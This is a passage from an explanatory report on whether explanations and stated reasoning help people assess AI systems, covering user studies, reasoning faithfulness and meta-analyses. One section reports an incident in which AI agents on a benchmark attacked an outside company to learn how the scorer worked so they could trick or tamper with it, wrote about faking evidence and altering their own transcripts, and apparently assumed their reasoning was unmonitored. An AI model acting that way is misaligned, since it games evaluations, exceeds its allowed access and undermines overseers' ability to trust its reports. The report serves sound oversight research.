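| Medium maze instead of an easy one, no explanation | Increased |
| Highlighted route added to an easy or medium maze | No clear change |
| Highlighted route added to a hard maze | Decreased |
| Route written out ("left, up, right…") instead of highlighted | Increased |
| Part of the route beyond the wall shown in blue, hard maze | Decreased to zero |
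| Bonus for each correct hard maze raised from 1 cent to 50 cents | Decreased |

Written routes were no better than no explanation, even though they contained the same information as the highlighted routes. People had to match each word of a written route to a square in the maze, and many evidently did not.

The finding of zero over-reliance comes from only 15 people, who each saw three wrong suggestions. Even if those 45 decisions were independent, a true over-reliance rate of 5 per cent would produce no errors about one time in ten. The finding still shows that over-reliance can become rare when an explanation makes the AI's mistake impossible to overlook.

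People seem to value an explanation roughly according to how much work it saves them. In the last study, participants could earn 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits if they also saw the AI's route. They were willing to give up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

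### What made the difference

If a highlighted route through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is correct, so the reader doesn't need to trust the AI or the explanation. A highlighted sentence in a beer review proves very little, because the reviewer may have changed their mind in the last line. To be sure, the reader has to read the whole review, as they would without the AI. Similarly, an argument for one answer to a logic question can sound right even when another answer is better.

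This may be why heatmaps improved performance in a study of visual inspection. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports two randomised experiments with people doing their usual kind of work. Factory workers approved or rejected electronic products from photographs, and radiologists decided whether chest X-rays showed lung lesions. In each experiment, one group saw only the AI's advice and the other also saw heatmaps.

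A heatmap shows an inspector where to look. If it marks one corner of a product, the inspector can examine that corner and usually see whether there is a defect, which takes far less effort than searching the whole image. The heatmap helps less when the AI has missed a defect, because nothing draws the inspector's attention to the right place.

The experiments also differed in what they compared explanations with. Bansal and colleagues showed their comparison group the AI's confidence, which people can use to judge when to be careful. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed theirs only the suggested exit from the maze and deliberately said nothing about how accurate the AI was. Part of the benefit of explanations in the maze experiments may therefore have come from the comparison group having less information. Vasconcelos and colleagues also warn that their explanations were "perfect", and that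 ordinary image highlights give only partial information about how a model works.

A route through a maze proves where the exit is, but no set of heatmaps can prove that a detector is sound. An explanation can, however, help an assessor prove that the detector is flawed. Suppose a heatmap suggests that the detector relies on orange vests, and this leads the assessor to a photograph in which it misses someone in a grey coat. Anyone can verify the miss from the photograph, even if the heatmap was unfaithful. Assessors can therefore use explanations more safely to look for failures than to confirm that there are none.

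### Air traffic controllers

Most of these participants were online workers whose only stake in the answer was a small bonus. Some recent studies have used small numbers of people whose work is closer to safety assessment.

In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) studied 11 experts, mostly instructors at a French training school, and 10 students about to finish their training there. An algorithm proposed changes of course to keep aircraft apart. In one condition, controllers saw only the proposed routes and the orders they would have to give. In the other, they saw a heatmap of the alternatives the algorithm had explored, with safe areas in green and dangerous ones in red. The heatmap showed what would happen on other routes, unlike a saliency map, which shows which inputs influenced an algorithm. A controller could use it to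 check whether an aircraft could turn left instead of right.

With the heatmap, participants were more willing to use the tool, and recordings of their brain activity indicated a lower mental workload. They did not expect the heatmap to improve their performance. Of the four outcomes tested, willingness and workload passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.048 and 0.034). Neither would pass the threshold of 0.0125 that a simple correction for four tests requires.

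In interviews, the experts preferred the version without the heatmap. They worried that the heatmap would clutter the display and hide important information, and saw more use for it in training and planning than in live control. The questionnaires showed no significant difference between experts' and students' responses to the heatmap, but a study of 21 people could easily have missed one.

The study measured attitudes and workload, not whether controllers accepted bad proposals. Lower workload could mean that the heatmap made the proposal easier to check, or that controllers checked it less because it looked reasonable. An assessment body could not tell from this result whether a similar display would make its reviewers' decisions safer or only make the reviewers more comfortable.

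### Doctors who could change the concepts

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that first identifies concepts a person can recognise, such as "plaque" and "scale" in a photograph of skin, and then bases its answer on them. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged ten photographs of either a melanoma or a harmless growth. They could move sliders to correct a concept or to see whether changing it altered the diagnosis. The model was right about 70 per cent of the photographs.

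Doctors agreed with the model 81.8 per cent of the time on photographs where they left the sliders alone. On photographs where they used the sliders, they had agreed with its original diagnosis only 65.6 per cent of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that the sliders helped doctors calibrate their trust. However, the doctors chose when to use the sliders, and may well have done so mainly when they already doubted the diagnosis. Accuracy was almost identical with adjustments (78.6 per cent) and without them (78.0 per cent).

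The published totals allow a rough estimate of over-reliance. The doctors, who were specialists, had an overall accuracy of 78.3 per cent and agreed with the model's first answer in 77.5 per cent of cases. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, these figures imply that they accepted about nine in ten of the model's correct suggestions and about half of its wrong ones. Every doctor saw the model's concepts, so the study cannot show whether they would have accepted more or fewer wrong suggestions without the concepts.

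The sliders may be more useful to an assessor than to a doctor. Only 14 of the 93 adjustments changed the model's diagnosis. When the diagnosis stays the same, a doctor with a patient waiting learns little, but an assessor learns that the model gives little weight to a feature specialists consider important and can ask the developer why.

Furby and colleagues also ran a study in which 104 lay participants, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from an accurate or a less accurate model. This study did include groups without explanations. Showing participants the concepts, such as the total value of their cards, raised accuracy from 84.6 to 91.0 per cent with the accurate model and from 78.1 to 81.4 per cent with the less accurate one. The combined improvement was only just statistically significant. Adding sliders did not significantly raise accuracy further.

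This favourable result fits the explanation from the mazes. Players can see their own cards, so they can check the model's addition in a second or two, whereas a doctor cannot check "plaque" as quickly or with as much certainty.

### Five engineers and a surgical image

Cho, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, gave people a task more like a safety check. During some operations, software aligns a live X-ray with an earlier three-dimensional scan to show the surgeon where the instruments are. Participants had to accept or reject the alignment, which counted as successful if the average error was below 2 millimetres, and a second AI advised them. The researchers chose five participants with engineering backgrounds to resemble industry staff who might oversee the safety of such systems.

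The study compared four conditions, one of which was the AI working alone. In the others, each participant judged 12 alignments unaided, 12 with the AI's opinion and 12 with its opinion plus explanations. The explanations were a Grad-CAM heatmap and an indication of whether the AI was certain. The researchers weighted the results to match how often each kind of case occurred in the full test set:

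| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 55% |
| People with AI | 71% |
| People with AI and explanations | 68% |
| AI alone | 76% |

Participants trusted the AI more and found it more helpful when its advice came with explanations, but they often failed to overrule it when it was wrong.

The difference between 71 and 68 per cent means almost nothing, because one person changing their mind about one image could account for it. To study different kinds of AI error, the researchers used equal numbers of four kinds of case: alignments that the AI had rightly accepted, rightly rejected, wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected. If the 12 alignments in each condition were split this way, the five participants made only 15 judgements of each kind per condition. Right rejections made up 53.4 per cent of the full test set, so each judgement of a right rejection moved the weighted accuracy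 by about 3.6 points.

A pilot with five engineers can reveal a common misunderstanding or show that the instructions are unclear. If half of all engineers would misread a heatmap in a particular way, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of the five would do so. If only one in ten would, the chance falls to 41 per cent. Five participants are too few to estimate how much explanations help on average or to rule out rarer misunderstandings.

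The AI in the study was also often wrong when it approved an alignment. It accepted 41.4 per cent of the alignments in the full test set, and almost half of those (18.8 per cent of the set) were misaligned. Since 72 per cent of all alignments were bad, a person who rejected every one would have scored higher than the participants did with the AI. An assessment body considering an AI as a second opinion should ask how often the AI's approvals are wrong, because its overall accuracy (76 per cent in this study) doesn't show this.

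### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people accept advice because it is easier than thinking, one remedy is to make them think first. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this idea using what they call cognitive forcing, a procedure designed so that people cannot simply accept an answer. For example, people might have to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's answer, or wait for that answer to appear. The participants were lay people judging photographs of meals.

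According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary, cognitive forcing reduced acceptance of wrong advice compared with ordinary explanations, but it also reduced acceptance of right advice. In signal-detection terms, this looks at least partly like a stricter criterion for accepting advice rather than a better ability to tell right advice from wrong. Participants also performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so an organisation that chose its procedure by asking reviewers what they preferred could choose the wrong one.

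Bansal and colleagues showed participants the AI's answer from the start, and suspect that it anchored participants' own answers. They recommend trying to have people answer first, and cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which showing the AI's prediction afterward was effective. In that experiment, people with the AI's help still did worse than the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues also point out that the AI saves people no time if they have to solve the problem first.

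An assessment body could adopt this remedy without new technology. Before opening the developer's heatmaps, the assessor would read the test results and hazard analysis, write down where the detector is most likely to fail and record a provisional judgement. After seeing the heatmaps, she would have to explain any change to what she had written. The extra time matters less in an assessment that lasts weeks than in a control room. Wrongly rejecting sound evidence would also be less serious, because the developer can reply.

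The assessor may become attached to her first opinion and read the heatmaps as confirmation of it. A list of possible failures should carry less of this risk than a verdict, since it gives her something to look for. These experiments did not test either version with assessors, and the measured benefits come from lay people making quick decisions about single cases.

### Evidence for and against each option

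In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Tim Miller (2023) proposes a larger change. He argues that an AI should give evidence for and against each possibility a person chooses to consider, instead of recommending an answer and justifying it. A doctor would see the evidence for and against each diagnosis she has in mind, but the AI would not recommend one. The paper does not test this approach in an experiment.

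Bansal and colleagues tested part of the idea by showing some participants evidence for both the AI's answer and the main alternative. In a beer review, for example, words that suggested a positive opinion had one colour and words that suggested a negative opinion had another. In the pilot study, compared with showing evidence for the AI's answer alone, this did less harm when the AI was wrong but also helped less when it was right. In the main study, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation.

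The researchers then tried showing evidence for the alternative only when the AI was unsure. Participants agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but again their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. They still had to work out the right answer after becoming suspicious, and they got no such warning when the AI was confident and wrong. All of these participants also saw the AI's recommendation, so the results do not show whether Miller's full proposal would work.

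Miller's approach suits an assessor's task well because she has hypotheses to compare. The developer could present the evidence that the trackside detector responds to the human form beside the evidence that it responds to orange clothing. The assessor would then easily see that photographs of track workers support both hypotheses and that she needs photographs of people in grey coats.

An assessment body could require this format in a safety case now. The main drawbacks are that it takes more of the developer's time and makes the document longer. As with TCAV, people can only test a hypothesis, such as the orange vests, if somebody thinks of it, so the assessor should add her own hypotheses to the developer's before she sees the evidence.

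### Training, rewards and easier checks

Training is the most obvious remedy but has the least evidence behind it in these experiments, none of which compared trained participants with untrained ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave everyone practice mazes with immediate feedback, including some in which the AI was wrong, and many participants still accepted wrong advice afterwards. The controllers in Cartocci and colleagues' study named training and debriefings as ways to build trust in the tool. Training that built trust without teaching people to notice when the tool is wrong could increase over-reliance.

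Discovering their own mistakes may influence people more than what they are told in training. Müller and Klausing's participants watched a video about overly similar concept images but still largely ignored the repeated backgrounds. Some of Bansal and colleagues' participants changed their approach after feedback. One followed the AI's advice on book reviews until it led to two wrong answers, then read every review carefully. But another, after making several mistakes on beer reviews, decided to accept the AI's recommendation every time.

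An assessment body could give its staff practice on systems with known faults and tell them which faults they missed. The exercises would need to include sound systems and convincing explanations of flawed ones, or staff might learn to reject everything. Until someone tests such a course with assessors, a body that introduces one should measure its results and not assume that it works.

The evidence for rewards is more direct. In the maze experiments, people relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer was worth more to them. Assessors' incentives differ from a payment of 50 cents a maze, but their employers do influence how difficult careful checking is. An assessor who has to justify every extra day to a manager has a reason to accept a plausible heatmap. Setting a budget for additional tests before the assessment begins would remove some of that pressure.

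The maze results also support making the checks easier. A developer could give the assessor access to the detector and a tool for producing counterfactuals, such as a photograph with the vest recoloured. The developer would have to do some engineering work and might expose confidential details of the system. The evidence that easier checks reduce over-reliance comes from lay people solving puzzles with perfect explanations, but an assessor who gets a misleading answer from the tool can at least run another test.

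## How well people judge a language model from its stated reasoning

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. Reasoning models write out long passages of reasoning before each answer, and many users treat this text as a record of how the model reached its conclusion.

An assessor may find a language model's stated reasoning harder to doubt than a heatmap. She knows that a heatmap needs interpreting, but the stated reasoning reads like a colleague's account and may even include remarks such as "wait, let me check that". She can't safely assume, as she usually could with a colleague, that the main reasons are there or that each step led to the next.

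Suppose the railway gives its camera images to a language model that writes its reasons before deciding whether to raise an alarm. One image shows a man in an orange vest. The model writes: "One person is visible, three metres from the nearest rail. He is standing still. No train is due for six minutes. No alarm is needed." An engineer then recolours the vest grey in the image, and the model raises the alarm. It now writes: "One person is visible, only three metres from the nearest rail. He may not notice an approaching train. An alarm is needed." The colour of the vest changed the decision, but neither explanation mentions it.

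If the model had put the man 30 metres from the rail, a careful reader with the photograph could have caught the mistake, but that reader could not have discovered the role of the vest from the stated reasoning.

### Catching mistakes in the text

People often miss even the mistakes in a model's reasoning that they could catch. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge whether each of 20 claims was true, for example that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that Neptune has more than 13 moons. The workers were in five groups of 16, and each group saw different material. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and 78 per cent of them reached the right verdict.

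The table divides the claims by whether GPT-3.5's ordinary, one-sided explanation was right, including for the groups that did not see it.

| What participants saw | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

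When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help. Each group made only about 70 judgements on such claims, so the percentages are rough.

Participants worked faster with only an explanation, taking about one minute per claim compared with two and a half minutes with only the passages. Those who had both took slightly longer than those who had only the passages, and were no more accurate overall. When the explanation was wrong, they were 11 points less accurate than the passages-only group, but the groups were so small that this gap could be due to chance.

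Showing arguments for and against an answer resembles Miller's proposal to present evidence on each side. Showing both raised people's accuracy by 21 points where the one-sided explanation was wrong and lowered it by 14 points where it was right. On these figures, this method produces more correct answers only if the model is right less than 60 per cent of the time. An assessor might still prefer it with a better model, because wrongful approvals do more harm than wrongful rejections.

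Participants who resisted a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled one claim false and then gave facts that supported it. Newer models may contradict themselves less often, which would remove a useful clue that an explanation is wrong.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested which kinds of mistake people notice. Their 800 online workers each read one account of why an AI had judged the behaviour in a picture and a short text to be morally acceptable or unacceptable. Some accounts were sound. The researchers had damaged the others by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error. The *d'* values below are calculated from the published rates, with a flagged flawed account as a hit and a flagged sound one as a false alarm:

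| Account | Flagged as containing an error | *d'* |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | about 0.7 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | about 1.5 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | about 1.4 |

Readers can see a contradiction or an invented detail on the page, but to notice a missing step they have to work out what should have been there. Some participants may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state. Yet missing steps were the most common error the researchers found in unaltered accounts from six AI models.

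People who missed an error trusted the AI almost as much as people who had read a sound explanation (3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale). Those who noticed an error rated their trust at 1.99 on average. It is uncertain whether noticing the error lowered their trust, because people who disliked the AI's verdict may have looked harder for errors.

Participants also flagged errors less often when the wording was more confident. They did so in 50.4 per cent of accounts with hedges such as "perhaps", 47.0 per cent of neutral accounts and 40.5 per cent of accounts with phrases such as "without doubt". These averages appear to include the sound accounts, since the flawed ones alone averaged about 58 per cent. The confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to flag anything (a higher *c*), rather than worse at telling flawed accounts from sound ones. Either way, a developer could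 reduce reviewers' objections by having the model write more confidently.

Like people, AI checkers often overlooked missing steps. Given a general instruction to look for errors, a checker found 31 per cent of them. With a list of error types, it found 79 per cent, and its false-alarm rate on sound accounts stayed at 20 per cent. An instruction to look specifically for missing steps raised detection to 90 per cent, but false alarms rose to 50 per cent. The list made the checker better at telling flawed accounts from sound ones, whereas the narrower instruction mostly made it more likely to report an error. A list might also help human assessors, but Park and colleagues did not test this.

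### Length and layout

The accounts in these experiments were short. In *When the Chain Breaks*, a 2026 study of how people diagnose errors in reasoning text, nine experienced users described the difficulties with longer ones. Many found the text too long, repetitive and poorly organised to form a clear picture of it. They lost track when the model corrected itself or returned to an earlier idea. Some users checked the initial plan, some checked the main assumptions, and some watched for repetition as a sign of difficulty, so two assessors could read the same text and examine largely different parts of it.

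A tidier layout of a model's reasoning may not help people find errors in it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning, including a plain sequence of steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller problems. They used GPT-5 to generate the texts and kept only problems that it solved correctly in all six formats. They then put a single known error, such as a wrong calculation, into some of the texts.

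The 50 participants preferred the plans and the smaller problems but were better at finding errors in the plain steps, a mismatch between preference and performance also seen with cognitive forcing. With the formats they preferred, participants more often flagged correct reasoning as wrong, and they reported high trust but little willingness to check the reasoning. The texts averaged fewer than four steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether a plan would help someone follow a hundred pages of reasoning.

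### Steps that matter and steps that do not

An error in a model's reasoning does not prove that its answer is wrong. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study of the structure of reasoning texts, found that models do not use most of the errors in these texts to derive the final answer. According to the study, one reason is that models often abandon a mistaken line of reasoning.

A model can also give a correct answer alongside invalid reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports experiments on very small models trained on artificial school mathematics problems, for which software can check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6 per cent of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. Another model, trained on reasoning that the researchers had swapped between unrelated problems, answered 82 per cent of familiar kinds of problem correctly but never produced valid reasoning. These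 models are far simpler than commercial ones, and the experiments did not measure faithfulness, but the results show that a correct answer is weak evidence that the stated reasoning is sound.

An assessor therefore needs to know which steps influenced the result. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell by reading. They took reasoning texts from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, on 15 simple mathematics problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. In symbols, an earlier sentence *c* influenced a later sentence *t* if:

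M(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁) ≉ M(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁ without *s*꜀)

Here *q* is the problem, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁ are the sentences before *t*, M gives the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means the two versions differ in meaning. The researchers removed randomness from the models' output, so any change had to come from the deletion.

The 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered 50 questions. In each, they saw four earlier sentences and picked the one whose removal would change a later sentence. They also saw how the changed sentence would begin. Participants averaged 29 per cent correct, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing, and the best participant scored 48 per cent. People with science or engineering backgrounds did no better than others, nor did people who spent longer on a question. On the 25 questions where at least half of participants agreed, the popular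 answer was correct on only ten.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model's reasoning later included the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader would naturally think this sentence depended on the earlier one that gives the sprint's length, but deleting that earlier sentence had no effect. It depended instead on the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."

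That example also shows a limit of the test: when a fact appears twice, deleting one mention may change nothing, even if the model needs the fact. The length of the sprint appears in the problem itself, so the model could restate it after the researchers had deleted the earlier mention. Deleting the remark about breaking the problem down changed what the model wrote next, but not necessarily its final answer. Participants who picked the sentence about the length may have been wrong about which sentence affected the next one but right about which information the answer needed.

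Accuracy differed greatly between the models, although Levy and colleagues call the failure universal. Participants scored 37.8 per cent on DeepSeek-R1's texts, well above chance, and 20.9 per cent on Qwen3's, slightly below chance. An assessor who has learnt to follow one model's reasoning may therefore not be able to follow another's.

### Causes that the text leaves out

Levy's participants could read the relevant sentence, but in the example of the orange vest, the text doesn't mention the cause. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) developed an automated way to find such unstated causes and tested it on seven models that made hiring, loan and university admission decisions.

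The method compares the model's decisions on two versions of each case, one with a feature and one without it. If the feature has no effect, about as many decisions should change in one direction as in the other. The method reports a feature when the imbalance is statistically significant and the model cites the feature as a reason in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

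In the railway example, the test might use 1,000 images, each with and without an orange vest. Suppose that adding the vest removes the alarm in 60 images and triggers it in 10. The vest then lowers the alarm rate by five percentage points, and the imbalance is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the model's stated reasons mention the vest in only six of those 70 cases, the method would report the vest as an influence that the reasons usually omit.

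Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected the first version because it considered the applicant's debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem, but approved the second, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed.

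Either loan decision would look reasonable by itself. An assessor could read hundreds of such decisions without finding a fault, because she would have to compare versions to see the evidence. The effects were also small, between 2.7 and 5.1 points for the hiring decisions, so she would need many comparisons to detect them.

The method also relies less on someone suspecting the fault first, which limited TCAV and saliency maps. A language model proposed the features to test after reading 30 sample cases, without seeing the decisions. Testing some of its proposals, such as fluency in Spanish and formal writing, revealed effects that earlier manual studies had not covered. Any feature the language model does not propose will still go untested.

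AI models also wrote the altered cases and judged whether the reasons cited a feature, so some errors are likely. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the method sometimes produces unlikely combinations, such as a Hispanic name with a Hindu affiliation, and a model might react to the oddity. They filtered the altered cases to reduce this problem. The seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may omit different causes. The results do not show that the models were hiding anything, since a model can omit a cause without intending to conceal it.

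### Inferring motive after an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cyber-security benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other.

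METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a case report, so there is no known right answer to score the investigators against. It is still useful because the investigators were specialists who had to judge from written reasoning, much as an assessor might.

They concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the goal of learning how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, not by stealing answers. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, writes in a summary with the same title that this was the most common motive in the agents' own reasoning, and that they sought the information to trick or tamper with the scorer. Other agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for shared infrastructure and credentials. Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

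The conclusion also rested on evidence beyond the reasoning. The agents' messages and actions also centred on the scorer, and many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. In their reasoning, agents wrote openly about faking evidence and recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. However, they seemed to believe that the scorer would not read their reasoning, and METR does not know why they believed this. A model that expects an assessor to read its reasoning might write less openly.

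METR describes its answers as preliminary and is less confident in them than in its findings on simpler incidents. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so the investigators delegated much of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR warns that its picture of how the agents it investigated reasoned may therefore be too charitable.

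GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5 per cent of the agents involved. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they could not rule this out and were not confident they would have detected it.

Their counts also depended on how strictly they defined a motive. In a narrow search, at least 20 per cent of the agents were clearly interested in altering their own transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50 per cent, but they used looser criteria that included some other kinds of tampering with the scorer. An assessor given such a figure needs the definition and some of the original text. OpenAI limited the published report to 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, so outside readers can check only a very small part of the evidence.

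The investigators also could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had withdrawn it after the incident. They therefore could not test the motive by changing the conditions, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with loan applications. For example, they could not tell new agents exactly how the scorer worked and see whether those agents still tried to break in.

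## What systematic reviews and meta-analyses find

Saliency maps helped people predict the decisions of a classifier that told huskies from wolves, but not those of one that confused two kinds of fox. Explanations led people to accept more wrong answers to logic questions, but fewer wrong routes through hard mazes. With results this mixed, developers and critics could each find an experiment to support their view of almost any explanation. A systematic review makes such selective citing harder because the reviewers collect every study that meets criteria they set in advance. A meta-analysis also combines the results into an average effect.

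### A count of saliency-map studies

For the 2024 review, Müller searched four databases for studies of how saliency maps affect people's performance. The studies had to use a real neural network and real maps, and measure something objective, such as accuracy or speed, rather than ratings of trust or clarity. By February 2024, the search had found 68 user studies from 52 publications.

Forty-seven of the studies compared saliency maps with a baseline without explanations. Of these, 26 (55.3 per cent) reported a benefit, 33 (70.2 per cent) a null effect and 14 (29.8 per cent) a negative effect. The figures overlap because one study can report different outcomes for different conditions or measures. In a 2019 study by Sayres and colleagues, for example, saliency maps helped doctors when a disease was present but led them to diagnose disease in healthy patients, so it counts as both a benefit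 and a negative effect.

These percentages do not measure how much the maps helped, because a study with a large benefit in every condition counts the same as one with a small benefit in one condition out of six. Small studies also distort the count. If saliency maps helped by 0.3 standard deviations and every study had 50 people in each group, only about a third of the studies would find a statistically significant benefit. The rest would report a null effect, and the count would make it look as if the maps usually fail.

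The count can also overstate how often the maps affected people's performance. Only 52.9 per cent of the 68 studies reported statistical analyses of performance, so some of the improvements and declines may be due to chance. Müller deliberately included weak studies to cover a wide range of conditions, and warns against reading too much into the percentages. The review's findings on when the maps helped are more useful.

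### When the AI is wrong and when it is right

Slightly more than half of the studies used AI-focused tasks, such as predicting the AI's answer or reporting whether it relied on an irrelevant feature. Most of the others used image-focused tasks, in which people classified the images themselves.

Saliency maps helped mostly when the AI was wrong in AI-focused tasks, where people judge the AI, but only when it was right in image-focused tasks, where they judge the image. Müller finds this plausible because the maps have a different purpose in each. In AI-focused tasks, a map should alert people to a mistake, while in image-focused tasks it should direct them to the right part of the image, which it can do only if the AI used that part.

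Signal-detection theory suggests a less favourable reading. Suppose people judging whether an AI's answers are wrong flag 40 per cent of the wrong answers and 10 per cent of the right ones without maps, and 60 per cent and 22 per cent with them. *d'* is about 1.0 with and without maps, so people are no better at telling wrong answers from right ones. They have only become readier to say that the AI is wrong, which makes the maps seem to help when it is wrong and do harm when it is right. In image-focused tasks, a greater readiness to agree with the AI would produce the opposite pattern, again without any improvement in judgement.

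Some of the evidence fits this reading. In the AI-focused studies where maps helped with wrong predictions, they made no difference or did harm when the prediction was right. In a 2023 study by Achtibat and colleagues, maps helped people more in recognising that an AI relied on an irrelevant feature than in recognising that it did not. For the trackside assessor, this would mean that maps are more useful for spotting a possible fault in a detector than for ruling one out.

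However, a shift in readiness cannot explain every result. In Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 experiment, SmoothGrad maps lowered the median rating of the faulty network but not that of the sound one.

### The strongest evidence concerns biases

Explanations helped most consistently when people had to find a bug or a bias. Müller cites eight publications for this, including both of Adebayo and colleagues' papers and Colin and colleagues' husky experiment. Two others rely on accounts from professional AI developers.

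This conclusion is somewhat generous. Müller counts Adebayo and colleagues' 2020 experiment as evidence that people were less likely to recommend a biased AI when they saw saliency maps, but every participant in that experiment saw the maps. Müller also acknowledges that Adebayo and colleagues thought the maps had limited value, because participants did not fully reject the biased networks.

Results for other AI-focused tasks were mixed. When people had to predict whether the AI would be right, two studies found that maps helped, two found that they did not, and one found that they helped only with wrong predictions. Maps consistently failed to help people understand why an AI confused two similar classes.

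Müller gives the same explanation that Colin and colleagues gave for the foxes: a saliency map helps only when knowing which parts of the image influenced the network's output answers the question.

### Little help with classifying images

Saliency maps rarely improved people's own classifications. They did not help laypeople classify everyday objects, and they made performance worse on very difficult pictures of similar animals. They usually did not help specialists either, including doctors reading medical images and sonar experts looking for mines.

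In some studies, what the map showed hardly mattered. People estimated ages from photographs of faces about as accurately with distorted maps as with normal ones. They probably already knew where to look and had difficulty estimating an age from wrinkles. More convincing maps can also do harm. In one study, well-placed highlights made people agree with the AI whether or not it was correct.

The maps did help people learn a new category, for example by showing which features distinguish similar species. Müller also expects them to help people find a target in a picture, because decades of research on visual inspection show that correct highlighting does. The review could not test this because the available studies of target detection compared people who had both the AI's advice and a map with people who had neither, so the benefit could have come from the advice alone. The 2024 experiments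 with factory workers and radiologists, which are not in the review, gave both groups the advice and found that heatmaps improved performance.

The division into two kinds of task is uncertain. Müller classified one study as image-focused because participants decided whether a fragment of a picture matched a word, and another as AI-focused because participants accepted or rejected an AI's label for a picture. The two tasks have the same structure, so another reviewer might have sorted some studies differently, which could weaken or strengthen the main pattern.

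### Average effects on decisions

Meta-analysts have estimated the size of the effect for decision tasks, using the standardised mean difference:

SMD = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without them) ÷ standard deviation

If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an SMD of 0.5 is a gain of five points.

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, started with 393 records and could use only nine articles. Many others did not report the necessary figures. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, included 27 articles. Both made two comparisons, shown here with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

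| | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI advice compared with no help | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Explained AI advice compared with unexplained advice | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Participants in the second comparison | 999 | 7,706 |

The first row mainly shows the value of the AI's advice, because the comparison group had no AI. Only the second row isolates the effect of the explanations. With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, Haag's effect size of 0.09 is a gain of 0.9 points, or about one more correct decision in every 110.

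The estimate therefore hardly changed between 2022 and 2026. Only Haag's result is statistically significant, because Haag had many more participants, which made the interval about a third as wide as Schemmer and colleagues'. The two analyses are not fully independent, because they share some articles and Haag took missing statistics for these from the earlier analysis.

The reviews also differ on what counts as an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues included confidence scores. In their comparison of AI advice with and without explanations, the most heavily weighted result (15.7 per cent of the total) came from an experiment that added only a confidence score to an AI's identification of dog breeds. Some people in Haag's comparison group saw a confidence score, which makes Haag's comparison a stricter test of explanations.

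### How far the averages can be trusted

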